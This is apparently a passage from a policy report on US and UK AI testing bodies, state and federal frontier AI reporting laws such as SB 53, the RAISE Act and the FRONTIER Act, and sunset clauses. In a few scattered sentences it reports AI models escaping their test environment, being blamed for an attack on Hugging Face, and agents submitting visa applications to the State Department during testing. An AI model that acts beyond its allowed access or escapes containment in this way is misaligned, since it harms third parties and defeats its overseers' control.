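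The bill would give CAISI no power over developers, but it would commission a study of whether the centre should have more powers and funding, and whether it should leave NIST. A critic could fairly call that a foothold, since an official recommendation would make the next expansion easier to propose. The study could also conclude that no new powers are necessary. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with concern for safety.

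The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, came out two days after the June order. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and have independent verification organisations, overseen by the Commerce Department, audit them. In Transformer's account, CAISI would leave NIST and license those auditors. A developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

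This would be CAISI's first regulatory power, and it would apply directly to auditors and only indirectly to developers. Probably no other proposal has come closer to making the testing body itself a regulator. The draft would also override many state laws, which most Democrats could not accept, and by July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

Besides Obernolte and the think tanks, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may want a competent examiner, or a federal one that is friendlier than California. Either way, CAISI has gained the kind of constituency Volokh describes, even though the centre has hardly grown.

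### Britain's larger institute

If more money and staff lead a testing body to gain regulatory power, the effect should appear first in Britain. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute survived a change of government in 2024, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

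Transformer reports that by mid-2026 UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer uses a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press uses $10 million. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million, about what IFP proposes for CAISI.

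UK AISI's larger budget seems to have bought better testing. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI has influence through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, and through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the evidence it supplies to existing regulators. A critic might reply that a body with access to the prime minister does not need formal powers to bring about restrictions.

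In Britain, the public push to give the institute more power came from politicians. The government's original plan for the institute ruled out making it a regulator. Labour's 2024 election manifesto then promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. In July 2026 Transformer still described the institute as having no regulatory powers. The institute may have encouraged Kyle's plan in private, but any encouragement had achieved little by then.

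### Evaluation bodies in twenty other jurisdictions

The best check on whether America and Britain are unusual is a survey of "AI middle powers", economies that matter in AI but host no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers relevant provisions in the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, as of 30 July 2026. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings. Only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

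The survey includes bodies whether or not they gained power, but it covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they are becoming regulators. Many have had little time to try. Their weakness may also have a cause other than restraint. A middle power has to govern models built abroad by companies it cannot license or tax, so there may be no licensing power worth seeking.

Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the authorities involved have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Binding duties mostly apply to businesses that use AI, such as platforms and supervised firms, and existing regulators enforce them. The pattern is similar in the United States, where export control officials held the powers that had real effect in 2026, and the proposed powers would give the NSA the leading role.

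The survey does cite one warning that a critic could use, a practitioner's forecast that voluntary commitments will become shared tests, common standards and market expectations "that function like regulation". Customers and insurers would then enforce the standards, so the testing bodies might never get new powers.

### Which predictions have held so far

The prediction that testing bodies outlast the circumstances that led to their creation has held in both countries. The American office survived the revocation of its founding order by the president. Its name and some of its purposes changed, but it continued the same basic work.

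Little evidence supports the prediction that such a body will press for its own expansion. CAISI's appropriation was no higher in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2024, and the administration gave the leading role in the June order to another agency. But the weakness of these bodies prompts outsiders to call for more government action. Transformer complained that CAISI "lacks money, authority and influence", and Schwab and colleagues treat missing duties as gaps for governments to close. Supporters of a purely informational body can therefore expect outsiders to demand that somebody act on its findings.

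Voluntary testing was followed, just over five months later, by a proposal for compulsory testing. As of 1 December 2026 it was still only a proposal, which the House had referred to two committees. The voluntary scheme probably did not cause it. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, before the United States had any AI testing body. A 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would have required evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the Hugging Face attack, someone in Congress would very likely have proposed mandatory reviews even without the June order. The order probably had more effect on the proposal's details, such as the choice of the NSA and the 30 days, than on whether anyone made one. The added escalation risk may therefore have been small.

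A ready-made scheme could matter more when Congress votes. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but the new Congress will be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

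The White House may also act first. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI, with a report due in early February 2027. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that private auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited Anthropic agents that had submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing as a reason for mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

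## Whether AI reporting laws have led to stricter ones

The first American reporting duty for frontier developers dates from October 2023. By the end of 2026 three states had enacted such duties, and Congress was considering a bill that would also require audits and create a power to suspend models. If the foothold objection is right, reporting duties should grow in this way. But a president abolished the first duty after less than 15 months, and several of the strictest proposals came before any state had a reporting law.

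### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110, relying on the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the government demand information from companies when assessing the industries that national defence depends on. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The duty gave the department no power to stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

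In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have turned these requests into regular quarterly reports. Critics questioned whether a law about defence production could support ongoing oversight of commercial AI. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The proposed rule never took effect.

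A reporting duty can therefore end quickly, at least when it rests on an executive order rather than a statute. But the order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, reappeared in California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the federal bill now before Congress. Officials had set it above the level of any model known in 2023, and later drafters probably kept it to avoid arguing over a new number. This is a mild case of Volokh's lower-cost mechanism, since the order made the later bills slightly easier to write. It doesn't show that any of those bills would have failed without the order.

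### California's bills did not start small

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was stricter than the frontier law California passed in 2025. Its first version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to receive developers' safety certifications and issue guidance. Amendments that August removed the division and left a smaller board. The amended bill would still have forbidden the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

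He then asked a group of researchers for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they favoured transparency, third-party evaluation and adverse event reporting. The report also warns that early policy choices can create "enduring path dependencies". It gives this as a reason to think about safety at the start, but the same claim is a premise of the foothold objection.

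SB 53 became law in September 2025. It kept the reporting duties and whistleblower protections but left out the ban on risky releases. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

In September 2026, California added two laws that mainly regulate AI evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom also convened an expert panel. It was due to advise in November on whether to require the companies that build the most powerful systems to let evaluators in permanently, and whether to define an adequate audit.

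SB 53 cannot have been the source of the idea for California's 2026 bills, although a light law in 2025 followed by more regulation in 2026 fits the pattern the foothold objection predicts. Legislators had introduced both SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and California's two-year session allowed them to carry the bills over. SB 53 may have helped the bills pass, because published safety frameworks give an auditor something to check.

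### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. As passed, the bill barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In this case an existing reporting law made a stricter bill milder, because the governor could cite it as a finished alternative.

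The amended RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, and it creates a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the office will ask for more power.

| Measure | Main duties | Who has the main duties | Responsible body | Maximum penalty |
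|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | Report training plans, security and safety-test results | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | None in the order itself |
| SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million for the framework | Office of Emergency Services for incidents; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
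| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Mostly the same thresholds as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The state had no earlier frontier reporting law, so it adopted reporting and auditing together. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that policymakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits, so Illinois legislators were not simply reacting to the incidents of 2026.

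### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft. The draft's audits would have taken place every six months and applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July.

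The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Size | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor each year; register; report risks from internal use |
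| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

A licensed verification organisation has a harder job than a large developer's auditor, who checks whether the company follows its own framework. The organisation must judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough, and the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes beyond the process rules that Casper and colleagues thought governments should adopt quickly. However, a company would not have to follow the organisation's recommendations. It would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate.

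If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could also challenge a final order in court. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

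This emergency power covers all three tiers, so a small developer that owes the government only reports could still receive a suspension order. A critic would say the bill allows reporting to lead to a ban within a single statute, since a report could supply the evidence for one. A supporter would answer that reports are meant to provide such evidence, and that the secretary must find an imminent danger before ordering a suspension.

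Some of the bill's provisions would make later expansion harder. The agency could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The registration duty resembles licensing, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the bill gives officials no general power to refuse a statement because they think the model is unsafe. The emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That could have complicated the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model through export controls in June, although the administration might have claimed a different ground.

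Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations and receive the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office. The bill also appropriates no money for it. An agency trying to expand itself would be unlikely to draft its founding law this way.

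States would lose the power to impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws this clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

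The bill is stricter than the June draft in several ways. It cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, adds the emergency power, and omits the three-year expiry on the draft's main duties. But it also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections and overrides fewer kinds of state law.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December.

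The new Congress may consider a different bill in 2027. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

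This matters for the foothold objection because the original override was part of the kind of bargain Volokh suggested. Under the July bill, developers would have accepted federal audits in return for protection from further state duties in the same areas. The November version would keep the audits but let states add to them.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill through the House on their own, but they need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.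 So some law is plausible, but a much stricter one would need either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

The FRONTIER Act will also have competitors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu plans to press for a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Neither proposal depends on a reporting law. Wiener will join the House, where he wants federal transparency rules and independently verified safety standards. His career is one of the more direct links between California's laws and a possible federal one, although his first frontier bill was the strict one.

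### Evidence that earlier laws helped

The wording of the federal bills is the best evidence that earlier laws made later ones easier. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports the law firm DLA Piper's observation that the June draft appears to draw on laws from California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and a billion dollars in damage, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's.

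The FRONTIER Act also broadens the definition of a critical safety incident that it borrows from SB 53. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill drops that condition, so a developer might have to report an escape that hurt nobody. This is an example of Volokh's small steps, because a reader could easily miss the change in an otherwise familiar definition. It would also close the gap IFP complained about after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment.

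State laws may also have helped a federal one by making companies and their allies want a single national rule. When the June draft appeared, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its Republican supporters, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gave the same reason for the FRONTIER Act. An opponent of AI regulation might therefore vote for federal audits to stop the states from passing something worse. This could happen without any lobbying by the state testing or reporting offices.

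Advocates of regulation expect state laws to have this influence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that she supports working with other countries partly because rules in one place prepare the way for rules in another. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she had become more optimistic about federal rules because of public engagement and because state laws were putting pressure on Congress, so her statement supports both explanations.

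A failed bill can also create momentum. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports in a state without a frontier reporting law. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Other Republicans may conclude that voters will not punish them for such a bill, although the primary had other issues too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia intends to bring the bill back.

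### Evidence that stricter rules were coming anyway

Some stricter proposals came before California's reporting law, SB 53, or at the same time, which counts against the view that reporting laws led to them. In 2024, SB 1047 proposed annual audits and a ban on risky releases. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test powerful models before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. They unveiled their bill the same week Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have been based on experience with that law.

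The licensed-verifier model also has a separate history. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a contributor from Fathom, an organisation that promotes the model, claims that Fathom's people developed it a decade ago, and describes bills and pilots from California to Connecticut. If the same advocates take a proposal to several legislatures, similar laws can appear one after another without any of them causing the next.

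The incidents of 2026 explain some of the timing. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack one week before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September. Representative Sam Liccardo complained to Saxena that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media.

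The attack does not explain the main design, however, because the June draft appeared more than a month earlier and already had compulsory audits and licensed verifiers. Even the emergency power may have been drafted before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, since that section runs to 16 pages of detailed procedure and the bill's text is timestamped 22 July, only about a day after the admission. The section could have been a response to Hugging Face's earlier disclosure, to Mythos in April, or to how the administration withdrew Fable in June. Bauer-Kahan also said that legislators had been moving towards a consensus on testing before the attacks.

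Voters wanted more regulation by then as well. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026 that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish whether California's reporting law changed people's beliefs. But Crowell & Moring mention that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, measures that have little to do with frontier reporting laws.

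### States that took a different route

Colorado is the clearest case of a state moving the other way, from restriction to disclosure. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to prevent discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The new law dropped many of the old one's testing requirements. The comparison is imperfect because Colorado's law dealt with everyday decisions such as hiring.

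Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 after similar bills had failed in the two previous years, even though CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked for a veto. Illinois required audits without first trying reporting alone. These cases show that a state can adopt broad or demanding rules without first adopting weaker versions itself. However, both states could have learned from California, so the cases do not show what would have happened in a country with no reporting laws.

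The number of bills is also a reason to be cautious about treating the order of laws as evidence that one led to another. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. With that many bills, a stricter law will often follow a milder one somewhere, even if the milder one did nothing to bring it about.

California has had the longest time to build on its frontier reporting law, SB 53, and its 2026 additions deal mostly with evaluators. In New York, SB 53 helped to weaken a bill that had already passed. The strongest case that reporting laws raise the risk of stricter ones is in Congress, where drafters reused the states' language and Republicans had a reason to seek one national rule. The state laws probably shaped the FRONTIER Act and may have hastened it. They are less likely to explain why Congress was considering audits or emergency powers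 at all, since other legislators had proposed comparable controls independently of those laws. State reporting laws therefore probably add some risk of stricter laws, but much less than the sequence from SB 53 to the FRONTIER Act would suggest.

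## Whether sunset clauses end programmes that should end

A new president can revoke an executive order on his first day, as Trump did with Biden's order imposing a reporting duty, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Critics who fear permanent institutions therefore often ask for a sunset clause.

### How an expiry date changes the vote

Opponents of a permanent federal law need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature to end it. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need all three to keep it. When neither side can get all three, the sunset clause ends a law that would otherwise have stayed in force.

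Deadlock can end good programmes as well as bad ones, even if useful programmes usually have enough support for renewal and harmful ones usually don't.

| | Votes to renew | Votes to repeal | Deadlock | Ends without a sunset | Ends with a sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful programme | 70% | 5% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Harmful programme | 30% | 25% | 45% | 25% | 70% |

If 80 out of 100 programmes are useful, sunset clauses would end 9 more of the harmful programmes than permanent laws would, but also 20 more of the useful ones. Someone might accept that if they think a harmful programme does far more harm than a useful one does good. A legislature can also revive a useful programme, though that may take years.

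Jacob Gersen's "Temporary Legislation" (2007) defends expiry dates because they let a legislature act on what it knows now and revise the law once it knows more, which suits a new and poorly understood risk. Rebecca Kysar's "Lasting Legislation" (2011) replies that Congress should normally pass permanent laws. Drawing heavily on tax provisions that Congress has repeatedly extended, she argues that expiry dates make planning harder and give lobbyists and legislators regular opportunities to trade favours. Gersen's case is stronger if legislators really do reconsider a law when it comes up for renewal, rather than mostly bargaining over it.

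### Powers, agencies and budgets

A sunset can apply to a power, a whole agency or its funding, and each answers a different part of the foothold objection.

| What expires | Which worry it answers | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A power, such as a right to demand reports | Powers adopted in an emergency outlast it | The agency, its staff and its tests |
| An agency | An organisation outlives its purpose | Its powers, if another body inherits them |
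| Funding | An agency grows larger than its work requires | The legal authority, which new money can revive |

Congress already decides CAISI's funding each year. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise money for the centre until 2032, but that date is a weak sunset, because Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending for 2024.

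### Surveillance powers that Congress kept renewing

After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, allowed the FBI to obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress renewed it several times while the NSA secretly relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most of the public, and many legislators, learned about the bulk collection only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

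Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the law that revived it the next day ended bulk collection. The deadline helped reformers, but only after legislators had learned from a leak what they were renewing. If Congress ever had to renew the framework for testing AI models, it would have the same difficulty knowing what it was renewing, because the framework is unpublished.

The provision lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not revive it. The House voted 278–136 for renewal and the Senate passed an amended version 80–16, but Trump threatened a veto and the chambers never agreed on a text. The power therefore ended through deadlock rather than because Congress rejected it.

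Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the most important recent test. It let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies could then search the collected messages for those to or from Americans. Congress passed the provision in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

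The 2024 renewal of Section 702 tightened the programme by writing the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data into law, but widened it by requiring more kinds of companies to cooperate. Searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had adopted the rules before Congress made them law, so the renewal explains only part of the drop.

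In 2026 Congress could agree only on short extensions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act deadline. The first added ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and the second added 45. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that a longer renewal passed the House but had no chance in the Senate, because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency.

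Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) describes signs of progress towards a three-year extension in the weeks before the deadline. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and it expired on 12 June.

This lapse was partly about the programme's merits. Many legislators had wanted a warrant requirement for years, and it is reasonable to ask who will hold a power before granting it. But Pulte's selection was an accident of timing, since the programme itself had not changed.

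The expiry of Section 702 has so far hardly reduced surveillance. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. Campaigners calculate that this will happen on 17 March 2027. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. After March, the government would generally need a court order for each target. It had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, so the programme could hardly continue on its present scale.

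Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want a renewal before the new Congress arrives. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, thinks it will have to be part of a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups oppose this. If the renewal is part of a larger bill, legislators may pass it without a separate vote on whether searches should require a warrant. Gersen's argument depends on Congress using the deadline to reconsider the law, and a vote on a huge defence or spending bill gives it little chance to do so.

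### Three laws that lapsed

The independent counsel law is the clearest example of a programme that ended on its merits. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, so that prosecutors outside the president's control could investigate senior officials. The law lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans were angry about the Iran-Contra investigation of the Reagan administration, and Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats were angry too, because of Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Starr himself told the Senate it should not renew the law. The law expired that June, and the Justice Department replaced it with rules for special counsels whom the attorney general appoints and can dismiss. Investigations already under way could continue, and the last closed in 2006.

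Congress could judge this law because it had 21 years of experience with it and both parties had been subjected to it. An AI testing programme might never give both parties the same reason to dislike it.

The chemical plant rules ended very differently. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk plants to assess their vulnerabilities and follow government-approved security plans. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend them. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop, and Rand Paul objected. The rules lapsed that month, and Congress had not restored them two years later.

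The timing makes it hard to see the lapse as a judgement on performance. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that the programme would need another seven to nine years to review the plants' security plans, yet Congress renewed it the following year. By the time the rules lapsed in 2023, officials had long since cleared most of the backlog. Paul was entitled to ask for closer scrutiny, but the Senate neither fully reviewed the programme nor voted it down.

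The cyber information-sharing law protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress passed it in 2015 for ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before the government shut down, and Nextgov's *Bill to end shutdown includes temporary cyber info-sharing law extension* (2025) reported that its renewal was part of the deal to reopen. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) records a six-week lapse that autumn and another of a few days from 31 January 2026. Two further extensions moved the expiry date to 30 September and then to 11 December 2026.

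Neither lapse happened because lawmakers decided the law had failed. Paul has again blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The provision would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with how companies share technical data about attacks.

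The lapses appear to have done modest damage. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that sharing continued during the first lapse, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group that shares threat information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change without a long-term extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), however, had warned that information exchange and even the market for security services might collapse if the protections disappeared. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law soon, so we can't tell from these brief lapses what a permanent one would do.

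This law also shows that a sunset clause does not end duties created by other laws. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. That duty would remain if the voluntary scheme expired. Similarly, if an AI reporting law led Congress to adopt licensing in a separate act, a sunset on the reporting law would leave the licensing in place.

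### What happened to agencies in Texas

These federal cases are well known because something dramatic happened when the laws came up for renewal. Texas's record is less selective because the state reviews most of its agencies on a regular schedule, usually every 12 years. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, has ten legislators and two members of the public. The commission's staff study an agency and publish recommendations, the commission holds hearings, and the legislature must then pass a bill for the agency to continue.

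By the early 2020s the commission had carried out more than 500 reviews. By the commission's own counts, the legislature had abolished roughly 40 agencies outright, fewer than one for every ten reviews, and had merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. Most of the rest continued, often with changes to their management or duties.

Even if mergers count as endings, just under a fifth of the Texas reviews ended an agency. The federal agencies Lewis studied ended at a rate of about 3.8% a year, which would mean more than a third over 12 years. The comparison is rough, because many of Lewis's agencies were not created by statute, but it gives no evidence that a sunset review makes an agency unusually likely to end.

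A high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews failed, since most agencies may deserve to continue. A review can also strengthen a regulator. In 2022 the commission's staff described the leaders of the state's environmental agency as "reluctant regulators". The following year the legislature kept the agency and raised its maximum daily fine for many violations from $25,000 to $40,000. This would please someone worried about capture but not someone worried about growing powers.

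Texas politicians have also used renewals as leverage. In 2017 the state medical board, which licenses doctors, was due to close because Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held up a bill to extend several agencies. He wanted a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called one, and legislators renewed the board. An unrelated quarrel had nearly closed an agency that hardly anyone wanted to abolish, even though the Texas process has professional staff and a fixed schedule.

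About three dozen states adopted sunset laws, mostly in the late 1970s, and around a third of them had suspended or repealed those laws by 1990. Reviews take a lot of legislators' time, and many of the boards they covered were too small for closure to save much.

### Expiry dates in AI bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would put a sunset clause on a strong power. The Energy Department's tests would be compulsory before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

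The bill would also require the department, which would run the temporary system, to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year of enactment. Legislators would have that plan about six years before they had to decide on renewal. A critic could reasonably ask for someone else to write it, or at least for an independent review like the ones in Texas.

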